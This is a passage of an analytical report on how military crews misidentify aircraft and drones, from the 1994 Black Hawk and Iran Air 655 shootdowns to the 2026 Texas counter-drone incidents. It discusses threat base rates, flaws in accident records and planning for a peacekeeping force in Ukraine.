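The 1994 case is the closest to peacekeeping. The Gulf War had been over for three years, and a coalition was keeping Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April two US F-15 fighters on a routine patrol shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The fullest public source is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), in which GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed the Air Force board's investigation.

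The F-15 pilots expected any aircraft already in the zone to be an intruder, mainly because of the way the coalition organised its flights. The F-15s were supposed to enter the zone first each day and search it. The daily schedule did list the Black Hawks, but with the words "as required" instead of flight times. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft knew that the helicopters were in the zone, but nobody on board told the F-15 pilots when they twice reported unknown contacts. Long exposure to attacks cannot explain the error, because before the incident coalition crews had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident and their fighters had shot down only one aircraft.

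The lead pilot's first encrypted IFF query brought a friendly reply that lasted about a second. He took it for an anomaly, and later queries brought no reply. The helicopters were using the wrong code in a simpler IFF mode, and the board's president blamed this for the lack of replies in that mode. GAO found this explanation wrong because, with the settings the pilots described, their equipment should have shown a reply whatever the code. Neither the board nor GAO could explain the missing encrypted replies. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters in other modes.

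The pilots then flew past to look at the helicopters. The leader saw them for three to four seconds, and the wingman saw them for two to three. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, and the leader mistook them for Hinds, armed Soviet-built helicopters that Iraq used. He told GAO that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. The wingman had not identified them but did not say so.

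According to the officer directing the mission from the ground, the pilots had enough time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and return before the helicopters could leave the zone. Standing orders also required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to a command officer on the AWACS, which officials said was meant to slow such encounters down, but the two pilots skipped this step. A week earlier, a command officer had ordered other F-15 pilots to break off an intercept, and the F-15 community had resented it.

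The board traced the misidentification through a chain of causes back to unclear guidance from headquarters. In its president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, some aircrews' understanding of the rules of engagement had become "over-simplified". Mission officials gave GAO another explanation, which the board had not discussed. F-15 and F-16 pilots were rivals, the F-16s had made the mission's only shootdown, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The task force commander thought this had made the F-15 pilots hurry. If so, a more accurate prior estimate of the threat would have helped only partly, because the pilots also wanted the contacts to be hostile.

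Like the crew of the Gettysburg, these pilots had too few harmless explanations for what they saw. Several early reforms addressed this. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. A force starting a ceasefire mission could do the same for observer flights before the first one takes off.

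### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at US positions in Iraq and then waited for a counterstrike. A few hours later, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain Of Mistakes In Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) summarises Iran's first factual report. According to that report, the military had cleared the flight for take-off, and the missile crew had not realigned their system after the unit moved. The operator reported a target, got no reply from his command and fired.

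Binnie (2020) identifies the system as a Tor-M1, a short-range tracked launcher, and says it was misaligned by 107 degrees. Iran's final report put the figure at 105. The airliner was coming from the airport, south-east of the launcher. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a government team that used classified intelligence, explains that on the operator's display it would probably have appeared to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

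This error made the aircraft appear to be in a part of the sky where the crew was expecting American missiles, when it was actually in one where nearly everything was an airliner. The radar echo was unchanged, but the prior that suited the apparent direction was badly wrong for the true one. Iran's only measure to protect flights was to clear them before take-off, which could not help an operator who saw a target that did not seem to come from the airport. A truce force that gives its batteries a list of approved flights would have the same problem if a battery's sensors put those flights in the wrong place.

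Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said soon afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That can apply only to the first missile, because the operator fired the second one 30 seconds later, after seeing the target continue on its path, according to Rappler's report on the Iranian findings. Iran's investigators also thought he could have recognised an airliner despite the false direction. The crew had been in position for about six hours and could have found the misalignment at any point.

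Iran's final report blames the operator, who it says fired without authorisation. According to the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*, Ukraine's foreign minister called the investigation biased and its evidence selective. The Canadian team had no information contradicting the claim that the operator lacked approval, but it put more blame on the senior officials who had stationed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and kept the airspace open without warning airlines.

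Canada had lost 55 citizens but could not examine the wreckage or question witnesses. Iran could do both, but had a reason to blame a junior soldier. The misalignment and the mistaken identification are the most reliable findings, because investigators with opposed interests accept both. How much the state of alert contributed to the error is less certain, since Iran has published little about the crew's training or orders.

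### Iran Air 655 and the label "assumed enemy"

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Iran and Iraq were at war. The United States was escorting tankers through the Gulf under peacetime rules of engagement, although its ships had fought Iranian forces in April. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and that morning the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats.

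Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which had recorded every track and every button the operators pressed (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*).

| | What crew members reported | What the tapes showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFF | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | A code in the mode that airliners also use, throughout the flight |
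| Altitude | Falling in the last half-minute | Rising from take-off until the missiles hit |
| Route | Veering towards the American ships | Inside its assigned airway, about three miles from the centre line |

The false IFF reading probably came from how an operator had set his equipment. He selected the aircraft as it took off and left his IFF equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew on. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. After the operator announced an F-14, only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner.

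The flight lasted seven minutes. The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. Fogarty found no negligence and concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

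A trained operator reported that a climbing aircraft was descending. Navy medical experts, who joined the inquiry after its hearings because the tapes and the testimony disagreed so sharply, suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. This has become the best-known explanation of the disaster, but Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have played a major role". He also thought the operator might have misread his display and confused range with altitude, a simpler mistake. Three others on watch supported the report of a descent, but nobody established whether they had reached that view independently.

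The two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Crowe also thought that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

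If Crowe was right, the most important error was a standing instruction, issued before the flight, that required US ships in the Gulf to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The instruction made threat the default assumption for airliners as well as fighters. Crist had it corrected. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that other changes included modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

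Even with a thousand or more airline flights a week in the Gulf, the odds that this aircraft was an airliner were hard to judge. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the same airport for the previous eight days. Only one airliner was due to leave there for the far side of the Gulf on 3 July, and it took off 27 minutes behind schedule. The crew had good reason to wonder whether the aircraft was a fighter, but even a fighter was unlikely to be attacking. Iran's last confirmed air attack on shipping had been five months earlier, and there was no record of an F-14 dropping bombs.

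The Navy's records could have reinforced the mistake. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf made 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Most airliners were probably easy to recognise, so crews did not challenge them. Anyone who learned from those challenges, or trained a model on them, would conclude that a suspicious aircraft was almost never civilian.

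### From the Stark to the Vincennes

Less than 14 months earlier, the crew of an American ship in the same gulf had waited too long. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, apparently in error. Iraqi pilots had been attacking tankers travelling to and from Iran, and the Stark's crew did not expect them to attack an American ship.

| | USS Stark, May 1987 | USS Vincennes, July 1988 |
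| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | Iraqi fighter with two anti-ship missiles | Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight |
| Crew's expectation | Iraqi aircraft attack tankers, not US ships | An Iranian fighter may join the gunboats' attack |
| Response | Two radio calls, no shot | Nine radio warnings, then two missiles |
| Deaths | 37 sailors | 290 passengers and crew |

From the table, the Navy appears to have overcorrected, and the official documents give this reading some support. Crowe wrote that after the attack on the Stark, commanders received revised rules of engagement and were told they did not have to wait to be shot at first. Fogarty listed the Stark among 16 reasons for the captain's decision, and elsewhere mentioned "the thought of the Stark incident" as one of the human pressures on the crew.

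Even so, no investigator concluded that the response to the Stark had caused the loss of flight 655, and Fogarty recommended leaving the rules unchanged. Some of the readiness to fire predated the attack on the Stark. An order dated September 1986, eight months earlier, warned that a suicide attacker might appear to be operating normally until the last moment. After the attack, Iranian mines damaged a tanker and a US frigate, and American and Iranian forces fought a day-long battle in April 1988. These events would have made crews tense even if the Stark had not been hit.

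The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the frigate's crew judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. Both crews knew about the Stark, so the revised rules alone cannot explain the shot. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying straight at it.

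The response to the Stark was therefore probably a contributing cause. It made waiting seem more dangerous, which lowers the threshold for firing, while the false reports of an F-14 in a dive made an attack seem more likely. Either change alone might not have been enough to prompt the decision to fire.

One attack should barely have changed the estimated base rate, because about 59,000 airline flights crossed the Gulf between the two incidents, at 1,000 a week. The attack on the Stark showed that a supposedly harmless air force could attack by mistake and that a crew could fail to use its defences in time. Better identification and faster defences against incoming missiles would have addressed both problems without making crews more willing to shoot at aircraft.

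### Beirut and Tower 22

A Navy inquiry found that the Stark's crew already had the authority to defend the ship. The US Marines in Beirut in 1983, who were part of a multinational peacekeeping force, had rules that reflected an expectation of peace. Sentries at their airport headquarters stood guard with no magazines in their rifles. On 23 October a suicide bomber drove a truck past the sentries before they could fire and into the building, killing 241 American service members.

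A commission appointed by the US defence secretary and led by retired Admiral Robert Long concluded that the mission statement and the rules of engagement had encouraged a mindset that left the force less prepared for terrorism. After a bomb wrecked the US embassy in April, the Marines guarding embassy sites had received wider authority to fire, but those at the airport, a few miles away, had kept the old rules.

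Looser rules would not have prevented all the deaths. The commission judged that the bomb was large enough to have caused heavy casualties even if it had exploded on the road, about 100 metres from the building. It also noted that the force had received more than 100 warnings of car bombs that year, few of them specific. If one warning in 100 comes true, that is too few to justify shooting at the next truck, but enough to justify putting up a strong barrier and housing the troops in several buildings, precautions that harm no innocent driver. A force can prepare for a rare attack without lowering its threshold for firing.

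A drone attack on Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killed three soldiers on 28 January 2024. People often cite it as a case of mistaken identity. Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston (2024), in *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan possibly confused with American*, quoted officials who said the next day that troops had probably mistaken the drone for an American one returning from a mission. *Enemy drone that killed US troops in Jordan was mistaken for a US drone* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) cites a preliminary report with the same explanation.

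The military's initial assessment, which emerged the following week, was different. Horton, Nakashima and Oakford's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported that the troops had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew low, and that no air defence system on the base could have shot it down. The earlier account had mentioned Coyote interceptors there, but Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, citing the later Army investigation, states that the base's only counter-drone defences were electronic. Mistaken identity is therefore an early theory that the military's assessment contradicts, not an established cause.

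The expectation of peace had affected Tower 22 well before the drone attack. Officials rated the base at lower risk than a nearby outpost in Syria. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that four months before the attack, the Army's regional headquarters refused the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones, because troops in the United States needed the only one available for training. Headquarters also refused a better radar. The investigators nevertheless criticised the base's own leaders for failing to "visualize risk".

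There were signs that the rating was out of date. A drone was brought down outside the perimeter in October, and soldiers saw small reconnaissance drones in the following weeks. According to Iran Times (2025), an intelligence warning reached the base about 90 minutes before the strike, while most of its 350 troops were asleep. Army investigators judged the attack most likely preventable and blamed complacency, indecision and negligence.

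Changing the decision threshold cannot help against a drone that nobody detects. When commanders move radars and interceptors away during a truce because attacks have become rare, they remove the means of noticing that attacks have resumed. Waking the troops and sending them to shelter would have done little harm even if the warning had been false, as with the barriers in Beirut.

### What a set of disasters can show

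Investigations are good at reconstructing how a particular error happened. The Aegis tapes prove that flight 655 was climbing, which interviews alone could not have established. Investigators can also identify conditions that probably changed the outcome, such as the missing flight times in 1994, but they are less able to say how much each one contributed. One official familiar with the Black Hawk investigation counted more than 130 separate mistakes, and nobody could test what would have happened if any one of them had been avoided.

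Early accounts deserve particular caution because they tend to repeat what the people involved believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. When Crowe later endorsed the inquiry, he put the principal blame on Iran. Military investigators have an interest in the result, and outsiders often lack access. For example, the US Defense Department refused to let GAO interview key officers in the disciplinary cases that followed the Black Hawk shootdown.

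These cases cannot show how often crews make either error, because investigators study the encounters that ended in deaths, and nights of high alert on which every aircraft landed safely produce no accident report. Four airliners left Tehran immediately before flight 752, under the same alert and in the same open airspace, and none was shot down. Researchers look at those five flights only because one was shot down, so the 20% rate among them cannot be taken as the rate at which crews make this error.

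The same gap makes it hard to measure causes. Suppose investigators find faulty IFF in nine of ten wrongful engagements. If IFF is also faulty in nine of ten encounters that end safely, the fault makes no difference to the risk. If it is faulty in only one safe encounter in 100, the fault raises the risk almost 900 times. The accident files would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a set of three wrongful engagements and three missed attacks does not show that the two errors are equally common, because the balance comes from how the cases were chosen.

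To estimate a rate, an army would need records of ordinary encounters, including every unknown aircraft that a crew tracked and left alone, and what each one turned out to be. The US Navy's count of 150 challenges in a month was a start, but it left out the aircraft that crews recognised without a challenge, which were probably most of the harmless traffic.

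## Counter-drone systems outside battle and in peace operations

Airports, border posts and peacekeeping bases could supply the missing records of ordinary encounters, because their sensors detect flying objects every day and hardly any of those objects are attacking. So far, authorities have mostly counted alarms and sightings without establishing what caused them. More is known about the few cases where someone fired, including two in Texas in February 2026.

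### Two shootings in Texas

Early that month, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso, fired a high-energy laser at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The Pentagon had lent them the weapon. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the loan. The military's border task force had no authority to shoot down drones in that area, but it had trained the officers to use the equipment.

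Accounts of what happened next differ. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that officials later identified the target as Mylar party balloons. In Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), a US official gave a similar account but mentioned only one balloon. Funk and Toropin's Associated Press article, *‘Our heads are exploding’* (2026), reports that the laser hit nothing. The Trump administration maintained, without offering evidence, that cartel drones had entered US airspace and that the military had disabled them. If the target was a balloon, this was a wrongful engagement whether or not the beam hit it.

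The shot caused trouble mainly on the ground, because CBP had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and can blind a pilot. The FAA was still assessing that risk, and The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff* reports that a meeting with the Pentagon was scheduled for 20 February. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (Altman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the FAA had warned the Pentagon it would have to close nearby airspace if it did not get enough time and information for its review.

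Late on 10 February the FAA ordered a ten-day halt to all flights within ten miles of El Paso, but lifted the order after about eight hours. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to other cities. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) attributes the closure to the dispute over the laser. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later said he did not think poor communication had caused the problems.

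About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso. DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates this to Wednesday 25 February, while Funk and Toropin say it happened on Thursday. CBP had launched the drone without telling the military task force. In a joint statement, the agencies called it a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

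One of DefenseScoop's sources said that the military had coordinated its use of the weapon with the FAA. If so, better coordination with the regulator did not prevent the error. The FAA can keep airliners away from the beam, but CBP was the agency that knew where the drone was. Altman reports that Pentagon guidance signed in December 2025 already allowed the military to share drone tracks with CBP's parent department. The soldiers still did not know about the flight, much as the fighter pilots over Iraq in 1994 did not know when the Black Hawks would fly.

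The border is an imperfect model for a truce, because unwelcome drones are common there. A homeland security official told Congress in 2025 that sensors detected about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the border. Smugglers use them to carry drugs and watch patrols, so the officers had good reason to think that a small object in the sky was a cartel drone. Armed attacks on US personnel are far rarer. A crew that treats every cartel drone as an attacker will therefore start with a much higher estimate of the threat than one that counts only armed drones. None of the published accounts describes how the weapon's software classified either target, so the incidents are not evidence of learned bias.

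### What the new safeguards cover

The government tested a similar laser, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. According to DefenseScoop, testers fired it for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767 to see what damage it would do. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic safety system would stop the laser from firing. The testers were puzzled when the laser once shut itself off, then found that it had picked up the signal of an airliner bound for Albuquerque, miles from the range.

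On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon and concluded that the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The agencies have not released the text of the agreement. Their published findings concern the danger to aircraft near or behind the target. A balloon sends no signal that could trigger the shut-off, and a government drone may not send one either. An officer of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the system had also held fire in tests with friendly and unknown aircraft, but he gave no numbers. It is unclear whether either February target would be safe today.

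The military began to use the laser against cartel drones in August. Lopez (2026) reports in *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* that soldiers stopped three drones they believed were linked to cartels. By 7 September the total had reached 11, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). Military officials told CBS that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA and that about 75% fewer drones were probing the border in the Rio Grande Valley.

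If that fall is real, the laser has lowered the base rate of threats its crew faces. Suppose that half of the small flying objects over the valley used to be cartel drones. If three-quarters of those disappear and the harmless traffic stays the same, the cartel share falls from 50% to 20% in less than two weeks. A crew that kept its August expectations would overestimate the threat, just as it would after a truce. But the officials compared only two short periods, and smugglers may have moved to another stretch of the border or be waiting to return.

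### What airport tests have measured

Airports have tested drone detectors for years, but little of the published evidence concerns false alarms. In July 2018 the FAA wrote to US airports about its early trials. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that radars lost hovering drones, heavy radio traffic around airports hid some drones' transmissions, and the systems produced many false sightings. The FAA advised airports not to buy the systems.

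A larger programme followed at five US airports. Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report that the FAA made 14,772 test flights with a fleet of 42 drones. Thirteen of the 21 detection technologies (62%) completed the programme, as did three of the nine technologies for stopping drones. The FAA removed some suppliers, mainly because of radio-frequency problems and poor performance. A detector that completed the programme may still raise many false alarms, and the presentation gives neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

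Test flights can show how many drones a detector finds. To measure false alarms, testers need to leave the sensors running when no drone is there and count the alarms. That is difficult at a busy airport, because they cannot rule out a stranger's drone nearby. A closed site makes this easier but lacks the birds, vehicles and radio traffic that set off alarms at an airport. The FAA (2025) announced further tests with more than 100 commercial drones off Cape May, New Jersey, but only over water and in daylight.

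Austin Gould of the US Transportation Security Administration told Defense Daily that people had reported about 200 cases of drone activity at Miami in 2021, while detection equipment had registered more than 20,000. He concluded that sightings by eye are unreliable. The equipment's count may also be unreliable, because it could include false tracks and several detections of the same drone. Most of the real drones presumably belonged to hobbyists and businesses. An airport's system is right to detect these drones, but a weapon that treats every drone as a threat would raise a false alarm.

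### How many European sightings were drones

In September 2025, reports of drones closed the airports of Copenhagen and Oslo for several hours, and similar reports soon came from much of Europe. Denmark's prime minister called the incidents in her country the most serious hybrid attacks on its critical infrastructure so far. Norwegian police closed their investigation in November because they had too little evidence that drones had been present (Reuters, *Norway police end Oslo airport drone probe, citing lack of evidence*). Danish police spent nine months on the Copenhagen case and could neither confirm nor rule out that there had been drones (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). The Danish armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' observations and technical data that drones had flown over military sites several times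 in September.

The Dutch newspaper Trouw made the broadest count, reported in The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). The table lists it alongside figures from the Belgian air traffic control company skeyes, the head of Germany's federal criminal police (quoted by DW, 2025), and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026).

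| Area and period | Reports | What is known about them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 European countries, August to November 2025 | About 60 | 4 confirmed Russian drones, at least 14 other explanations, 40 unverifiable |
| Belgian controlled airspace, 2025 | 46, up from 8 in 2024 | 24 came from a single wave in November |
| Germany, most of 2025 | Over 1,000 | Police suspect a state actor but gave no number of confirmed cases |
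| Baltic states, January 2025 to May 2026 | At least 24 | Some drones were Russian and some Ukrainian |

Confirmed Russian drones made up about 7% of the sightings in Trouw's count. Three of the 14 sightings with other explanations seem to have been hobby or tourist drones, which leaves 11 that were not drones, such as ordinary aircraft, ships and stars. For the remaining 40, Trouw found no picture, radar record or debris that could confirm a drone. They could still have been drones, since a small drone can fly home and leave no trace. If all 40 were Russian drones, the Russian share would be 73%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 73%. That range is too wide to set a threat prior.

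Trouw found that all four confirmed cases were in Poland, Romania and Moldova, which border Ukraine. Even an exact average across all 11 countries would therefore probably be too low as a prior for a battery in eastern Poland and too high for one at a Scandinavian airport.

The number of reports may also depend as much on public attention as on the number of drones. Belgium's reports surged in November 2025 and, according to skeyes, returned to normal in December. Somebody may have flown drones for a month and then stopped, or people may have looked at the sky more often while drones were in the news. Both would produce the same figures. A forecasting model trained on such reports could end up predicting public worry about drones instead of drone flights.

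The Baltic cases raise a different problem, because many of the drones there were real. European officials and the Ukrainian government have confirmed that some belonged to Ukraine's military. A Ukrainian attack drone that strays into Estonia or Latvia is not attacking either country, but it may carry explosives. An air-defence crew has to decide whose drone it is and whether it is dangerous, but a single "hostile" score combines the two questions.

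Less than a week after the Copenhagen closure, Danish soldiers at the Borris training range in western Jutland fired 43 shots at objects they took for drones. B.T.'s *Ordførere* (2026) reports that a Norwegian passenger plane flew over the range at 2,800 metres during the period when residents heard shooting. The armed forces had given a different time for the shots. Grimnes's *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (2026) reports that the head of the Danish army acknowledged on 1 October 2026 that soldiers had fired while the plane was passing.

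B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026) reports that the armed forces still think the targets were probably drones and that the soldiers insist they never shot at an aircraft. Nobody has shown that the soldiers mistook the airliner for a drone. But the recorded time of the shooting was wrong, so anyone who compared the shots with flight data would have checked the wrong traffic. The discrepancy came to light because residents had noticed when the shooting took place. An army that wants to label ambiguous objects from flight plans needs accurate clocks and logs.

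### Denmark buys software to join up its sensors

Two days before that admission, Denmark signed a contract for new counter-drone command software from the Danish company Systematic. According to Militarnyi's *Denmark Orders AI-Based Command and Control System to Counter Drones* (2026), one part of the software combines information from across the country into a shared picture for military and civilian agencies. Another can use computer vision and anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity. The software will receive sensor data from a nationwide system that Denmark ordered from the defence company Terma in August 2026.

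Systematic calls this the first known contract by a NATO country for such a system that is ready from the outset to integrate AI analysis. According to Militarnyi, the software will support users from the first detection of a suspicious drone to the decision on how to respond. This does not mean it will decide when to fire, but it could strongly influence that decision, because an operator with two minutes to decide will look first at whatever the software has flagged.

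A shared picture could prevent errors like the one at Fort Hancock if every agency enters its own flights. It could also let several sensors confirm an alarm before anyone acts. Anomaly detection is less obviously suited to quiet conditions, because nearly all unusual objects in a country at peace will be harmless. The system's performance will also depend on which past events its developers treat as real drones. If they include the September 2025 sightings, which the police could neither confirm nor rule out, they will have to decide how to label them. Neither company has settled these questions in its published plans.

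### Drones over peacekeepers and ceasefire monitors

In a peace operation, the parties may know whose drone it was and still disagree about whether it was a threat. On 26 October 2025, 11 months after Israel and Hezbollah agreed to a ceasefire, peacekeepers from the UN force UNIFIL brought down an Israeli drone near Kfar Kila in southern Lebanon. UNIFIL said that the drone had flown aggressively over a patrol and that the peacekeepers had taken defensive countermeasures. The Israeli military said that the drone had been gathering routine intelligence and posed no threat, and that the peacekeepers had deliberately shot at it.

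UNIFIL also reported that another Israeli drone later dropped a grenade near a patrol and that an Israeli tank fired towards the peacekeepers. Israel acknowledged the grenade but denied firing at UNIFIL. Nobody was hurt. IFF or a better classifier would not have resolved the dispute, which was about the drone's purpose. If engineers used the incident to recalibrate a system, they would label the drone hostile under UNIFIL's account and harmless under Israel's. A score of "90% hostile" can be well calibrated only if people agree on which objects were hostile.

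From 2014 to 2022, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran a ceasefire monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine that flew long-range camera drones and small quadcopters. Its reports recorded many cases of probable jamming, and of small-arms fire that the monitors judged to be aimed at their drones, from both sides of the front line. The mission stopped its long-range flights in 2016 after losing several aircraft, resumed them in 2018, and lost another aircraft over separatist-held territory that October.

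Some gunners may have mistaken the monitors' drones for enemy scouts, since a quadcopter looks much the same whoever flies it. Others probably wanted to stop the monitors from seeing weapons that the ceasefire banned. The reports show that somebody fired, but usually not why, so we cannot count these cases as mistaken identity. Better training or lower threat priors would not have prevented the deliberate shootings.

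In July 2020 the parties agreed to stop flying their own aircraft along the line. After that, any drone in the area should have belonged either to the monitors or to someone breaking the agreement. Such a ban could greatly help air defenders because it removes many ambiguous objects. But the interference continued, and in April 2021 jamming of satellite navigation grounded some of the mission's long-range drones. A jammer that runs all the time affects every aircraft in range without classifying any of them, so raising a decision threshold does not protect the monitors. The jamming also disrupts the monitors' count of violations, which the defenders need to estimate the new base rate.

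In February 2024, a German crew made an error similar to the one that led to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. The frigate Hessen was protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea as part of an EU mission when it detected a drone that did not identify itself. According to the German defence ministry, the crew checked with allied forces, but none recognised the drone. The frigate fired two missiles, but both failed for technical reasons. The drone was an American Reaper, reportedly flying for a different operation.

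The crew was right to expect attacks in the area, and the next day it shot down two drones launched by the Houthis. It also asked whether the drone belonged to an ally, which the Patriot crew had been unable to do, but it got no answer from anyone who knew about the flight. The lack of a claim is strong evidence of a threat only if the crew has reached everyone who might be flying a drone. The Reaper survived because the missiles were faulty, so a list of aircraft lost to friendly fire would omit this error.

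### The force planned for Ukraine

All of these problems could arise in Ukraine if European governments send troops there after a ceasefire. The war was continuing in early December 2026, so the force remains a plan. UNITED24 Media's *European Peacekeepers Could Return Fire Against Russian Forces in Ukraine After Ceasefire* summarises The Guardian's November reporting on it. Britain and France would lead the force outside NATO and station it away from the front line. Its rules of engagement would allow troops to defend themselves against Russian attacks, including drone attacks. An official familiar with the plans said any engagement would be "defensive in nature".

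Britain and France planned to rehearse the deployment in Poland in November with 2,800 people from 11 countries. The mission might also include fighter patrols to help reopen Ukraine's commercial airports and a Turkish-led operation to clear mines from the Black Sea.

Published plans leave out the details that would decide most encounters with drones, including how sure a crew must be before it fires, who has to approve the shot, and whether an unarmed reconnaissance drone counts as an attack. It is also unclear whether troops could shoot at an attack drone flying past them towards a Ukrainian city. If "defensive" covers only the force itself, the crew must judge where the drone is going as well as what it is. The Lebanese case suggests the force and Russia would disagree about some of these judgements. Governments may have good reasons to keep the exact rules secret, since an opponent could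 exploit them.

Reopening the airports would change air traffic more than anything else in the plan. Crews have seen hardly any airliners over Ukraine during the war, and models trained on wartime data have had hardly any examples to learn from. The force's own fighters would arrive at about the same time, and Ukrainian drones may still be flying in large numbers. Troops from 11 or more countries would need a shared, up-to-date list of all these flights.

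They would also need reliable links to receive it. The force is expected to avoid depending on the US satellite network Starlink. In October 2026, restrictions on Starshield, its military version, disrupted Ukrainian interceptor drone missions before the provider lifted the restrictions. European systems would reduce the risk from a similar decision in Washington but would not prevent jamming. A battery that lost its connection would be in much the same position as the isolated Patriot crew in 2003.

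### Why the force may still come under attack

Many European officials and analysts worry more that a force would underestimate the threat. In September 2025 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that Western troops would be legitimate targets if they arrived while the fighting continued, and that he saw no need for them after a peace agreement. Russia's long-range drones could also reach the force anywhere in Ukraine, since the Geran-2, a Russian version of the Shahed, can fly up to 2,500 kilometres.

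Zvenyhorodskyi (2026) argues in *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* that Moscow is using drone flights into other European countries to test how well NATO members can intercept drones and how their populations react, and that the flights are not just spillover from the war. If Moscow decides that these countries are badly prepared, he expects the flights to continue after a ceasefire in Ukraine, and warns that it could use drones on a much larger scale. His main example is the night in September 2025 when around two dozen Russian drones crossed into Poland and forced four airports to close.

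This argument is about Russia's intentions, which outsiders cannot observe directly. NATO's secretary general was cautious about whether the flights into Poland were deliberate, although the Polish government and the EU called them a deliberate violation. Zvenyhorodskyi also writes about NATO territory, not troops in Ukraine. But if Russia is willing to send drones into NATO countries, it would be risky to assume that Russia would spare a smaller force outside NATO.

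According to his account, most of the drones that Russia has sent into European countries carried no explosives, which makes the threat harder to calibrate. A crew in Ukraine might therefore see many Russian drones of a familiar type and find that nearly all of them were unarmed. Shooting at every one could give Russia a pretext to end the truce, but if the crew learned to let them pass, an armed drone could later follow the same route. A better estimate of how many drones were armed would not tell the crew which ones were, because armed and unarmed drones would look much the same on radar.

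The force can reduce this dilemma before any drone appears by taking the kind of precautions that were missing in Beirut and at Tower 22, such as dispersed quarters and early warning. The parties to a ceasefire could also agree to ban drones from a zone around the force's bases. A drone inside that zone might still not be an attacker, as the monitors' experience in eastern Ukraine suggests, but crews would have fewer innocent explanations to consider and both sides would know the rule in advance.

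## How forces reset, retrain and retire weapon systems

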